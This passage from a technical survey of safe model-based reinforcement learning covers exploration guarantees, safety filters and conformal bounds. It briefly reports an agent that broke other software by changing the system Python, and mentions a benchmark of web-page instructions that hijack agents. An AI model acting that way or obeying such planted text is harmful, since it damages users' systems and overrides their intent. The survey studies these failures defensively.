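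The check lowered the success rate in several tasks where the planner had not been exploiting the model, in one case from 67% to 52%. Before using it, Tian and colleagues recommend measuring, on about 50 problems, how often the planner abandons a working plan for a failing one. This requires carrying out the plans, including the bad ones, so for dangerous tasks it needs a simulator. The check can also miss errors because its small network learns from the same data as the world model. If that data covers only dry floors, the check will pass a prediction that the robot will brake normally on ice.

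Comparing predictions with what actually happens avoids this problem. On the slippery floor in *Nothing to Disagree About*, the gap between the predicted and observed next image doubled, and after an unexpected shove to the block it grew fivefold. Remonda and colleagues describe other such comparisons. An agent can check whether the real state lies within the model's predicted range, or predict the outcome of the rest of its plan again from the real state and see whether the expected states or rewards have changed. Like CAP's feedback rule, these tests work only after the agent has acted, but they can detect an error after a single step instead of a whole episode, which may leave time to brake.

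### Repairing the model

Penalties and tests do not correct the model's errors. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) corrects them by running the planner's action sequences in the true simulator, recording the outcomes, and training the model further on them. This targets the mistakes that the planner would exploit. But the planner may find new ones after each round, so the process has to be repeated.

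Bhamidipaty and colleagues aim to correct the model without collecting new experience. In their method, RENEW, a person compares two imagined rollouts and chooses the more physically realistic one. Asking which is better at the task would make the model's errors worse, because people might choose a rollout that reaches the goal by passing through a wall. Training then raises the probability that the model gives to the realistic rollout. To save effort, most questions are about situations where ensemble members disagree. With 1,600 answers, the share of correct predictions in a 10-by-10 maze rose from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions came from random situations.

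RENEW is so far a proof of concept, tested with a program that had access to the true dynamics in place of human judges. Learning a model from scratch this way took about a million answers to match what could be learned from 1,000 recorded steps. People would notice a robot passing through a wall, but probably not a braking distance that is 20 cm too short. Because RENEW chooses questions on which the members disagree, it will seldom ask about an error they all share. To find those errors, an agent has to gather real data in places it doesn't yet know, without causing harm.

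## Staying safe while exploring

A learned model improves only where the agent collects data, but a pessimistic agent avoids the places where its model is poor. Suppose the quickest route to the robot's goal runs through a narrow gap between two pillars. The robot has never driven there, and one of its five models predicts that it will scrape a pillar. A planner that relies on the most pessimistic prediction takes the long way round. The robot then collects no data in the gap, so its models keep disagreeing about it and the robot never takes the shorter route. CAP, which penalises uncertainty, can get stuck in the same way while the penalty is high.

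Ordinary learners reduce their uncertainty by trying unfamiliar actions. A safe learner has to learn about the gap before entering it. The robot can drive slowly past a single pillar, or stop at the mouth of the gap, to learn how precisely it steers. Each of these steps also reduces the model's uncertainty about similar steps inside the gap. Once the plausible outcomes of going a little further in no longer include a collision, the robot can do so and learn from there.

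Seeking reward doesn't reliably lead to this behaviour, because driving past a single pillar may earn nothing. The agent needs a separate reason to visit places that are safe and informative but unrewarding.

### Why the first policy has to be safe already

The robot has no data before its first move. Imagine two robots parked in front of a pillar, identical except that one has its motors wired backwards. A command that moves one robot away from the pillar drives the other into it, and no algorithm can tell which robot it controls until it has sent a command. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls safety without prior knowledge unrealistic, and Vignola and colleagues call the problem ill-posed. Even sending no command relies on prior knowledge, since it is harmless for a robot on wheels but not for a drone in the air.

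Both groups assume that the agent starts with at least one safe policy, which may perform the task badly. This policy can come from a simulator or recorded data. As and colleagues require only that it actually stays within the cost budget, which nobody can confirm without knowing the dynamics. Vignola and colleagues require a policy that stays below the budget by some margin under every version of the dynamics that prior knowledge allows. This requirement is stronger, but an engineer can at least try to check it.

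Both methods also need the known bound $B$ on how far the true dynamics can differ from the prior guess. Without it, the robot could drive on one patch of floor and learn nothing about the next patch, which might be ice.

### Widening the safe set before seeking reward

ActSafe maintains a set $\mathcal S_n$ of policies that it considers safe after $n$ episodes. It also maintains a set $\mathcal M_n$ of plausible models, which contains every version of the dynamics that has stayed within the Gaussian process's predicted range after each episode so far. It judges a policy by the highest expected cost that any plausible model gives it:

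$$P_n(\pi)=\max_{f\in\mathcal M_n} J_C(\pi,f).$$

New data can only remove models from the set, so this worst-case cost can fall but never rise. A new policy $\pi$ joins the safe set if some policy $\pi'$ already in it satisfies

$$P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le b,$$

where $b$ is the budget and $D$ limits how much extra cost the difference between the two policies' actions could cause. Suppose the budget is 25 and a safe policy has a worst-case cost of 18. Policies within a distance of 7 can join. If further episodes bring the worst-case cost down to 12, policies within a distance of 13 can join. The agent therefore gains access to new behaviour by learning more about behaviour it already considers safe.

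In the first stage, the agent ignores the task's reward. It picks the policy from the safe set whose path passes through the most total uncertainty:

$$\max_{\pi\in\mathcal S_n}\;\max_{f\in\mathcal M_n}\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t}\|\sigma_{n-1}(s_t,a_t)\|\Big].$$

The agent is optimistic about how much it will learn and pessimistic about cost. After a fixed number of episodes $n^*$, the second stage begins, and the agent looks for the highest-reward policy in the safe set.

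As and colleagues assume Gaussian noise, the bound $B$, an initial safe policy, and continuous dynamics, costs and policies. Under these assumptions, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, and that after $n^*$ episodes, the agent's policy achieves a reward within $\varepsilon$ of that of the best policy it could have reached by widening the safe set step by step. The second guarantee doesn't cover policies that the agent could reach only by going through unsafe ones. For example, a robot that passes a pillar on the left may never learn to pass it on the right if every policy in between hits the pillar.

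The theorem shows that safe exploration is possible in principle, but nobody could run the algorithm in this form on a real robot. The required $n^*$ grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of exploratory episodes by at least 64. The distance $D$ is also a very strict measure. In a 1,000-step episode with costs between 0 and 1, a distance of 7 lets the change in actions shift the next state by, on average, at most seven millionths of the noise's standard deviation.

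### A safe average still allows accidents

The guarantee limits only the average cost, so it still allows individual violations. If a crash destroys the robot and counts as a cost of 1, a budget of 0.01 allows an average of one crash per hundred episodes. Over 5,000 episodes, the length of training in ActSafe's larger experiments, the robot could crash 50 times on average without contradicting the theorem. The probability $1-\delta$ applies to whether the guarantee holds, not to whether an episode is free of accidents.

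A budget of zero would rule out violations, but no policy could meet it under the theorem's assumptions, because Gaussian noise always has a tiny chance of pushing the system into an unsafe state. Vignola and colleagues state the same limitation for their method and name rules that hold in every state as an important direction for future work. Controlling an average is reasonable for a robot that bumps into light objects, but not for a machine that can kill someone.

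### ActSafe in practice

For small problems, As and colleagues approximate the worst case by simulating each plan several times with the Gaussian process and taking the highest cost. They tested this on a pendulum with a speed limit and on a cart-pole whose cart had to stay near the centre. Over ten episodes of exploration, ActSafe incurred no cost in either task. A version that planned with the average model exceeded the limits, as did OPAX, an earlier method that seeks uncertainty without regard to safety. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than both.

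To handle camera images, the algorithm replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of recurrent latent models and adds a penalty $\lambda\|\sigma_n\|$ for disagreement between them to the predicted cost, with $\lambda$ tuned by hand. The theorem does not cover this version, which also needs a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which nothing penalises unsafe behaviour. As and colleagues compare the warm-up to collecting data under supervision and point out that it provides less than 5% of all the data. It still lasts 200 full episodes, and on a real robot somebody would have to make those episodes safe by other means.

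After the warm-up, ActSafe exceeded the budget of 25 much less than its competitors on three Safety Gym tasks. The competitors included a version of SafeDreamer and LAMBDA, whose development was also led by As. LAMBDA earned slightly more reward than ActSafe. On versions of the tasks that give almost no reward until the robot reaches its target, ActSafe did far better than an agent that pursued only reward, and exceeded the budget only once.

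Some of this safety comes from the optimiser rather than the treatment of uncertainty. ActSafe uses a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows in proportion to $1/(b-J_C)$ for each extra unit of predicted cost $J_C$, where $b$ is the budget. With a budget of 25, the penalty grows ten times faster at a cost of 24 than at 15, and a hundred times faster at 24.9 than at 15. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, the barrier acts before the policy goes over budget. When As and colleagues replaced the barrier with LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian and changed nothing else, the agent no longer stayed within budget throughout training.

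Safety constraints can speed up exploration. On a cart-pole task with rare rewards, a million exploratory steps were enough for ActSafe, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. OPAX spent part of its time in unsafe states, where there was nothing useful to find. The advantage should disappear in tasks where the route to the reward passes close to unsafe states.

### Enforcing the budget on a sample of models

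ActSafe's practical versions give up the guarantee because nobody can compute the maximum over all plausible models. Vignola and colleagues wanted a proof that covers an algorithm computers can run. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws $M$ complete models at random from the Gaussian process before learning starts, and a policy must stay within the budget in every one. If $M$ is large enough, at least one model is probably close to the true dynamics, and a policy that is safe in that model is nearly safe in reality. SBSRL doesn't have to identify that model, because the policy must be safe in all of them. After each episode, SBSRL trims every model to the range consistent with the new data.

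The proof depends on how many models are enough. Let $p$ be a lower limit on the chance that one random model stays within $\zeta$ of the truth everywhere. All $M$ models miss with probability at most $(1-p)^M$, and this has to be no larger than $\delta$. That gives

$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)},\qquad p=\exp\!\Big(-d\,\big(\tfrac12B^2+\varphi(\zeta)\big)\Big),$$

where $d$ is the number of state variables. The small-ball exponent $\varphi(\zeta)$ measures how rarely a random function from the Gaussian process stays within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere. With $B=1$, $\varphi=2$ and $\delta=0.05$, each extra state variable multiplies the required number by about 12.

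| State variables | Models required | Chance that 30 models include a close one, according to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 440 | 18% |
| 4 | about 66,000 | 0.14% |
| 7 | about 120 million | less than 0.0001% |
| 10 | about $2\times10^{11}$ | less than 0.0001% |

An exponent of 2 is also optimistic. To cover the gap between the closest model and reality, SBSRL lowers the budget by $\zeta\sqrt d\,T^2C_{\max}/\sigma_w$, where $T$ is the episode length, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost of a step and $\sigma_w$ the noise. The starting policy's safety margin must exceed this reduction. With two state variables, 100 steps, costs up to 1, noise of 0.01 and a margin of 5, $\zeta$ must be below 0.0000035. A random function almost never stays that close to zero, so the true exponent would be much larger than 2 and the required number of models far higher than in the table.

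In their experiments, Vignola and colleagues used 30 models with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks. Thirty is far fewer than the bound requires, even for two state variables. The bound doesn't apply to the neural networks because they are not random draws from a Gaussian process, and the researchers describe this version as a heuristic. The bound covers the worst case, so a small sample may still be safe in practice, but the evidence for that has to come from the experiments, not the proof.

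### Exploring only when necessary

In each episode, SBSRL picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that satisfy the budget in every model and encounter a minimum total uncertainty. It has no separate exploration stage and adds no exploration bonus to the reward.

Suppose the minimum is 2. If the safe policy with the most reward already passes through a total uncertainty of 3, the agent follows it. If that policy reaches only 1.2, the agent instead picks the highest-reward safe policy that reaches at least 2. Exploration ends when no safe policy reaches the minimum, because the agent then knows the outcome of every policy it is allowed to try. Vignola and colleagues prove that this happens after a finite number of episodes, and that the final policy's reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the reward of the best policy the agent could reach through small, safe changes.

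In practice, the minimum is set by hand. If it is too high, no safe policy meets it, so the algorithm drops the requirement early and optimises only for reward. If it is too low, learning takes longer. The designer has to choose this threshold instead of the weight of an exploration bonus. A poor choice should reduce reward but not safety, since the budget applies either way.

On the pendulum, SBSRL learned a good policy faster than ActSafe with either three or five episodes of pure exploration. It satisfied the constraint throughout on both the pendulum and the cart-pole. These runs drew a fresh prediction at every step instead of using complete models, so the proof doesn't cover them either. A separate test used a version closer to the theory, which drew complete models once at the start, and it also had no violations. That is reassuring, but both systems are small and the test used only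 five random seeds.

Vignola and colleagues gave the neural-network version harder tests on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot. For each task, they trained five starting points from recorded data and continued each one with five random seeds, for 25 runs per task. They report that SBSRL stayed within the budget throughout training, measured as an average over several test episodes. A similar algorithm without pessimism went over budget in some tasks. On the cart-pole, ensembles larger than five left more room below the budget but earned slightly less reward.

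They then trained the models on 25,000 steps recorded with a safe but slow policy, and went on to train the real race car for 75 episodes with each of three seeds. The car had to reach a goal behind tyres, and the cost was the kinetic energy it lost in collisions. It earned more reward than the starting policy and stayed within its cost budget of 15. The budget allowed light contact with the tyres, so runs that counted as safe were not always free of collisions.

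### Starting from a cautious policy

ActSafe's theorem covers only the reward of the final policy, so the robot may do nothing useful while it explores. Wendl, As and colleagues object to this in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026). Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or recorded data and uses it as a fallback and a guide to the task.

At each step, a second policy proposes an action. SOOPER adds the cost of the episode so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the robot took that action and then handed control to the cautious policy. If the total is below the budget, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. For example, ignoring discounting, if the budget is 25 and the cost so far is 12, the robot may take an action with an estimate of 9 but not one with an estimate of 14. The robot can therefore enter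 places that the cautious policy would never visit, as long as the cautious policy could still finish the episode within budget.

The second policy trains on imagined rollouts that stop wherever the cautious policy would take over. At that point, it receives a low estimate of the reward that the cautious policy would have earned from there. If the cautious policy would earn 10 and a safe alternative would earn 20, the second policy learns to choose the alternative. A bonus for uncertainty also encourages it to explore.

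Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected cost stays within budget in every episode. They also show that the total reward lost over $N$ episodes, compared with the best safe policy, is at most roughly $\sqrt N$ times a factor that reflects how complex the dynamics are. If that factor grows slowly, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero, so the agent can't perform badly for long. This improves on ActSafe's guarantee. However, the proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe under every plausible model.

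SOOPER was the only method that kept to the constraints in all five simulated tasks, whose dynamics differed from those the cautious policy had trained on. On the same kind of real race car, it started with a policy from a simulator and roughly doubled its reward over five runs without exceeding the budget. It also safely improved a policy trained on 25,000 real steps, about ten minutes of driving.

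Another test shows why the starting policy should know something about the task, even though a policy that stands still can satisfy the safety assumption. Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal in a navigation task and compared SOOPER's fallback with one that only brakes. Braking kept the robot within budget but slowed its learning. Agents that had only the braking fallback, or that used the cautious policy purely as a safeguard and learned the task from scratch, failed to learn it within 200 episodes.

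SOOPER's weak point may be its bonus. On the cart-pole, it earned less reward when the bonus was smaller or larger than the best value. Vignola and colleagues compared their own method, SBSRL, with SOOPER on the five simulated tasks, starting both from the same data. Both stayed safe and SBSRL earned more reward, but an independent comparison would be more convincing.

### When the starting policy is not safe

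*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2025) examines a harder case, where a robot has to work among obstacles missing from its recorded data. FOSP first trains a SafeDreamer-style world model and a policy on recordings alone. During this stage, it estimates the chance $u$ that the policy will ever break the safety rule from a given state. The policy's training objective weights gaining reward by $1-u$ and reducing cost by $u$, so at $u=0.8$ cost counts four times as much as reward.

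The robot then continues to learn in the real world. FOSP freezes the pretrained policy and trains a new one alongside it. At every step, each policy proposes an action, which is scored by its expected reward minus its expected cost, with reward and cost on a common scale. The robot chooses between the two actions at random, favouring the one with the higher score. If the scores are 0.6 and 0.5 and the temperature is 0.1, it picks the higher-scoring action 73% of the time. This should prevent the sudden drop in performance that often occurs when a pretrained policy starts to learn again, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because the robot takes one of the two actions even if both are dangerous.

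On five simulated Safety-Gymnasium tasks with camera images, half a million steps of further learning raised the reward on every task and lowered the cost. FOSP's average final cost was 0.54 per episode, compared with 1.0 for SafeDreamer after the same pretraining, and it earned about 30% more reward.

Cao and colleagues then had a real Franka arm reach for targets past unfamiliar obstacles, with 20 attempts per task at each stage.

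| Task | Success before, during and after further learning (%) | Collisions before, during and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40, 45, 65 | 50, 40, 20 |
| 2 | 30, 35, 60 | 50, 45, 30 |
| 3 | 20, 40, 50 | 60, 40, 20 |

Over all three tasks, the arm's collisions fell from 32 in 60 attempts to 14 in 60 after only 40 updates to the networks. During the learning, however, the arm hit an obstacle in 25 of 60 attempts. The paper describes the method as adapting while maintaining safety, which fits the simulations much better than the arm.

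ActSafe, SBSRL and SOOPER guarantee safety only from a safe start, and the arm experiment also shows how easily that central assumption can fail. The arm's starting policy had been trained specifically to avoid collisions, yet it collided in more than half of its attempts once the obstacles changed. The race car had a much easier start, with a policy or data from the same task.

Safer recordings do not necessarily produce a safer policy. When Cao and colleagues varied the mix of recordings in simulation, mostly safe data produced an aggressive policy that often broke the rules, while mostly unsafe data produced one that was too timid to explore. They attribute both failures to the world model, which predicts cost poorly when it has seen too few examples of either kind. An engineer who records only safe driving, as is natural with an expensive robot, may therefore start with a policy that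 doesn't recognise danger.

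## Checking actions at run time and falling back to a safe policy

An engineer can still use a policy that fails to recognise danger if something else checks its actions before the robot carries them out. A safety filter does this with a model and a fallback, which is a second policy whose only job is to stay safe. At every step:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The model predicts the state that would follow.
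3. The filter estimates whether the fallback could keep the robot safe from that state.
4. If it could, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise the filter alters the action or replaces it with the fallback's.

The car from earlier sections is travelling at 20 m/s and needs 25 metres to brake to a stop. Each 0.1-second step at that speed covers 2 metres. When a pedestrian is 28 metres ahead, the filter lets the policy hold its speed for another step, because 26 metres would remain. At 26 metres, another step would leave only 24, so the filter brakes and the car stops one metre short of the pedestrian.

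The fallback has to keep the robot safe from the state in which it takes over, and the warning has to come early enough for the fallback to work. If the model is right, the check in step 3 ensures both, because after every accepted action the fallback can still keep the robot safe. Planners that require every plan to end in a safe set similarly ensure that a safe option remains at the next step. The method still requires a known fallback and a starting state from which that fallback is safe.

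### Simulating the task policy or the fallback

Some systems simulate the task policy instead. *Nightmare Dreamer* (Oseni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains two policies inside one world model, a control actor that pursues reward and a safe actor that minimises cost. The safe actor also gets a bonus for behaving like the control actor, so that it still makes progress on the task. Before each move, the algorithm simulates the control actor's next few steps and adds up the predicted cost. If the total exceeds a budget, the safe actor chooses the move.

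With a short horizon, this rule can switch too late for the safe actor to help, just as a planner can brake too late. It can also switch too early if the horizon is long, because a predicted collision 50 steps away doesn't require intervention yet if the safe actor could still prevent it by taking over 20 steps from now.

Oseni and colleagues tested the method on tasks in which a robot drives in circles and each step outside a boundary counts as a violation. The method reached almost zero violations within a million steps, while the model-free methods they compared it with trained for 10 million. A robot that crosses the boundary can drive back, so a late warning does little harm. The results also cover only two simple robots and include no comparison with another model-based method, so they are weak evidence about dangers that can't be undone.

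A planner can also serve as the fallback. Agha, Kayalibay and colleagues (2025) present CASE in *Exploring Under Constraints with Model-Based Actor-Critic and Safety Filters*. CASE trains a policy under constraints in a learned model and uses planning-based safety filters as backup policies. They report fewer violations during learning than with other recent constrained model-based methods. A planner can find a safe way out of the robot's exact situation, but it needs time to compute one and can miss dangers beyond its planning horizon.

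### How many imagined rollouts are enough

When outcomes are random, one safe rollout is weak evidence that an action is safe, so the filter has to simulate several and estimate the probability of a violation. If that probability is $p$, then $m$ independent rollouts are all safe with probability $(1-p)^m$. If all $m$ rollouts are safe, setting this expression to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper confidence bound on $p$.

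| Rollouts, all safe | Highest risk not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A filter checks every action, so even a small risk per check adds up. Suppose an engineer accepts a 5% chance of a violation over an episode of 100 steps and divides it evenly. Each action may then carry a risk of 0.05%, and the filter needs about 6,000 rollouts, all of them safe, to confirm that with 95% confidence. To be 95% confident about all 100 actions together, it needs about 15,200 safe rollouts per action. These figures cover only the risk that the model predicts, not the model's own errors.

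### Rules that unfold over time

A single state doesn't always show whether an agent has broken a rule. In the Atari game Seaquest, for example, a submarine rescues divers, and a designer might require it to surface within 30 steps of picking one up. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) handles such rules with an automaton, a small state machine that tracks progress through a rule. The automaton for the Seaquest rule has 31 states and mostly counts steps. Combining its state with the game's state turns the rule into the familiar problem of avoiding unsafe states.

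RECREG trains a backup policy solely to minimise the chance of ever breaking the rule. The filter simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy, and accepts the action if the chance of a violation is below a limit $\epsilon_t$ for that step. The limits must add up to at most the total permitted risk $\epsilon$. Dividing the risk evenly across steps makes the agent too cautious, so Goodall and Belardinelli suggest keeping a running budget and subtracting only the immediate risk of each step.

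If the filter's estimates are correct and the backup policy is safe enough from the start, a theorem limits the chance of a violation to $\epsilon$, whatever the task policy proposes. (The theorem needs a small repair. As stated, it allows the backup policy a starting risk of up to $\epsilon$ and the accepted actions another $\epsilon$ between them. If the backup policy makes one risky move and the task policy then takes over, the total can approach $2\epsilon$.)

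Getting correct estimates from data is much harder. For small worlds with unknown dynamics, the proof requires the agent to have tried every action in every state on the order of

$$\Big(\frac{H^*}{\epsilon'}\Big)^2|\mathcal S|\,\ln\frac{|\mathcal A||\mathcal S|}{\delta}$$

times. Here $H^*$ is the number of steps within which danger must show itself, $\epsilon'$ is at most the risk limit per step, $\delta$ is the chance that the estimates are wrong, and $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With 64 states, four actions, $H^*=10$, $\epsilon'=0.0005$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 200 billion tries of each action in each state, if the constant that the formula leaves out is close to 1.

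RECREG needs far less data in practice. It reached the required safety level in almost all of a set of small test worlds, including when it had to learn the dynamics. When it knew the dynamics, it also earned more reward than ProbShield, an earlier method with formal guarantees, in all four worlds where Goodall and Belardinelli compared them. In one of these four, though, it followed the rules in 95.1% of episodes, slightly below the 96% target.

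The Seaquest version uses DreamerV3's world model, whose memory replaces the automaton. It got more reward than two other safe methods built on DreamerV3 and had a low violation rate, but the formal guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate enough.

### Learning the point of no return

A filter can avoid simulating thousands of rollouts at run time if a network learns beforehand which states are irrecoverable. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, train such a network inside a world model that works from camera images. People label images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns a margin $\ell(z)$ that is positive for safe latent states and negative for failures. The network then learns

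$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a \mathbb E\big[V(z')\big]\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the next latent state that the world model predicts. $V$ records the worst moment that lies ahead if the robot acts as safely as it can. If the best available actions lead through margins of 3, 1 and 2, $V$ is 1. If they lead through 3, −1 and 2, $V$ is −1, because a safe ending doesn't undo a failure on the way. A negative $V$ in a state that still looks safe means that the robot can no longer avoid failure.

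Training also produces the fallback, a policy that picks the actions with the highest $V$. At run time the filter predicts one step ahead and hands over to the fallback if $V$ drops to a small positive threshold. (In practice training uses a discounted version of the equation, which is easier to learn.)

Nakamura and colleagues first tested this on a simulated car, where they could calculate the right answer. The filter that worked from images classified states almost as well as one that knew the car's exact position. Their $F_1$ scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, were 0.984 and 0.987. The image-based filter's fallback avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 difficult starting points, compared with 246 for the other filter.

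They then tested their filter on a simulated arm that had to lift a block from between two others without knocking either over. The table compares the filter with SQRL, whose critic estimates the probability of a violation, using 50 attempts for each method.

| Filter | Safe success (%) | Violation (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68 | 28 | 4 |
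| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8 | 22 | 70 |
| Latent safety filter | 80 | 20 | 0 |

In one recorded failure, the value network flagged the state 14 steps before the blocks had fallen, when they were beginning to tip. The classifier alone detected the failure only after they had fallen. A fallback needs that early warning, but one attempt in five still ended in a violation.

The same design worked on a real robot arm picking up an open bag of sweets. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 were random movements and 150 ended in a spill. When a badly trained policy controlled the arm, the filter reduced the number of attempts with a spill by 63.6%, which is consistent with a fall from 11 to 4 in 15 attempts. It did not interfere with a well-trained policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 attempts. The test was small, but it covered a task whose physics would be hard to model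 by hand.

Later work has made these filters more flexible. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify at run time what counts as a failure by supplying an image of it. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a camera-based filter that a real Unitree G1 humanoid uses to avoid obstacles.

### When the world model imagines an escape

A value network trained in imagination is only as accurate as the world model's predictions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* gives the example of a simulated car that drives into a forbidden area missing from the training data. The world model predicts that the car will jump back to a safe place, so the filter learns that entering the area is harmless.

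The paper's own filter, UNISafe, counts a predicted step as a failure if the ensemble's disagreement about it exceeds a threshold. The value network therefore learns to avoid these steps just as it avoids collisions. The threshold is set on held-out data so that nearly all familiar steps fall below it.

In 1,000 attempts at pulling a block from a simulated stack, 41% failed without a filter, 30% with the plain latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe overrode 38% of actions and left 8% of attempts unfinished, compared with 7% and 1% for the plain filter. A version of UNISafe that did not separate lack of data from random noise failed slightly less often (18%) but left 28% of attempts unfinished. This is good evidence for separating the two kinds of uncertainty, since noise alone is a poor reason to stop.

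### From past errors to a guarantee

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set a limit on its next one. Suppose an engineer holds out 99 real transitions, measures the model's error on each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the next error arises in the same way, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th error. In general, with $n$ errors and an allowed failure rate of $\delta$, the limit is the error at position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$.

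The method makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, and an inaccurate model gets a wide limit. It requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability.

In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) build a planner on this idea. Their world model compresses each camera image into a code and tracks recent changes in the code as a stand-in for speed. A second network predicts the shape of the likely error for each state and action as an ellipsoid, and conformal prediction sets the ellipsoid's size. The planner divides the plan's allowed failure rate $\delta$ equally among its $T$ steps, so each step gets $\delta/T$. With $\delta=0.05$ and 20 steps, each step's rate is 0.25%, and the engineer needs at least 399 held-out errors to get a finite limit on the error.

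The planner chooses a path together with corrections for small deviations from it. It then computes a tube around the path that contains every latent state the robot could reach if errors stay within the permitted size. The whole tube must lie close to the calibration data and in a region that a classifier predicts is safe. The classifier's threshold also comes from conformal prediction, applied to images of violations.

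The theorem guarantees that the real latent states stay inside the tube for all $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$. It doesn't cover the additional risk that the classifier mistakes a violation for a safe state. It also assumes that the planned ellipsoids are large enough for the states the robot actually reaches, and that the corrections work for every permitted error.

The next table shows the percentage of 35 or so simulated attempts that broke no safety rule.

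| Task | With tubes | Same planner without tubes | Latent safety filter | No safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-link arm, joint limit | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Moving a cube, height limit | 94 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Two arms moving a rope past an obstacle | 100 | 69 | 37 | 54 |

The gap between the first two columns is strong evidence that allowing for model error matters, since the planner is otherwise much the same. The latent filter's results are harder to interpret. On the rope task it did worse than no filter, which probably reflects how well its value network was trained for this test more than the filter's design. The tubes are also slow, taking 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per decision, whereas Nakamura and colleagues' filter ran 15 times a second.

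### When the policy changes the data

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail. Nath and colleagues calibrate on randomised rollouts, but a planner or a filter doesn't act at random. Suppose hard braking makes up 1% of the calibration steps. A limit can fail on every braking step and still cover 95% of all steps. A filter that brakes hard in response to danger produces these steps just when an error does the most harm.

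Recalibrating with the filter on would help, but a new limit makes the filter intervene in different places, which changes the data again. *When World Models Lie* lists this problem as a limitation of its theorem, because the calibration recordings may contain no recovery actions.

The paper's filter therefore keeps adjusting the limit while the robot works. After each step, it uses the error in its latest prediction to update the allowed miss rate $\alpha_t$:

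$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{miss}_t).$$

The term $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the limit and 0 otherwise. With the paper's settings of $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which widens the next limit, and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01. The filter then finds the lowest safety value among all latent states within the limit and bases its decision on that value.

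Without assuming exchangeability, the share of misses over $T$ steps stays within $17/T$ of 20%, which is between 18.3% and 21.7% over 1,000 steps. This guarantee is modest because the misses may all come just before an accident. The filter also caps the limit to avoid excessive pessimism, and the guarantee for the capped version does require exchangeability.

In a simulated test, a car drove onto a patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's ensemble barely reacted and the car crashed, while the adaptive filter detected that its predictions were wrong and steered away. The researchers also ran 480 trials with a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the adaptive filter received delayed images, it rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best alternative. The filter needed about 40 milliseconds per decision, roughly twice as long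 as the other methods but still fast enough.

### Predicting the result of a click

Agents that operate computers can also cause damage that appears only later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sets up a programming project by changing the computer's own version of Python. The project runs, but other software that relied on the old version breaks.

SafePred uses a language model as its world model. Before each action, the model predicts in words what the screen will show next and how the action will affect the task in the long run, then lists the safety rules the action would break. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent must revise its plan and propose a different action.

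Chen and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the agent. OS-Harm is a set of desktop tasks in which an agent could cause harm, and WASP tests whether instructions hidden in web pages can hijack an agent. HarmonyGuard checks each action without predicting its consequences.

| Protection | OS-Harm: obeyed rules (%) | OS-Harm: completed (%) | WASP: obeyed rules (%) | WASP: completed (%) |
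|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| General safety prompt | 95.0 | 16.0 | 77.4 | 54.8 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

SafePred did best on both counts, but the evidence that prediction itself helps is weaker than the table suggests. Looking ahead is meant to catch delayed risks, and on the OS-Harm tasks with such risks, the unprotected agent already obeyed the rules 93.2% of the time. The rise to 100% corresponds to three tasks out of 44. When the systems labelled single actions as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe actions. Weaker language models predicted less well because they often rated reasonable exploration as high risk. *SeerGuard* (2026) applies a similar check to phone apps and also screens the user's instruction before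 the agent starts.

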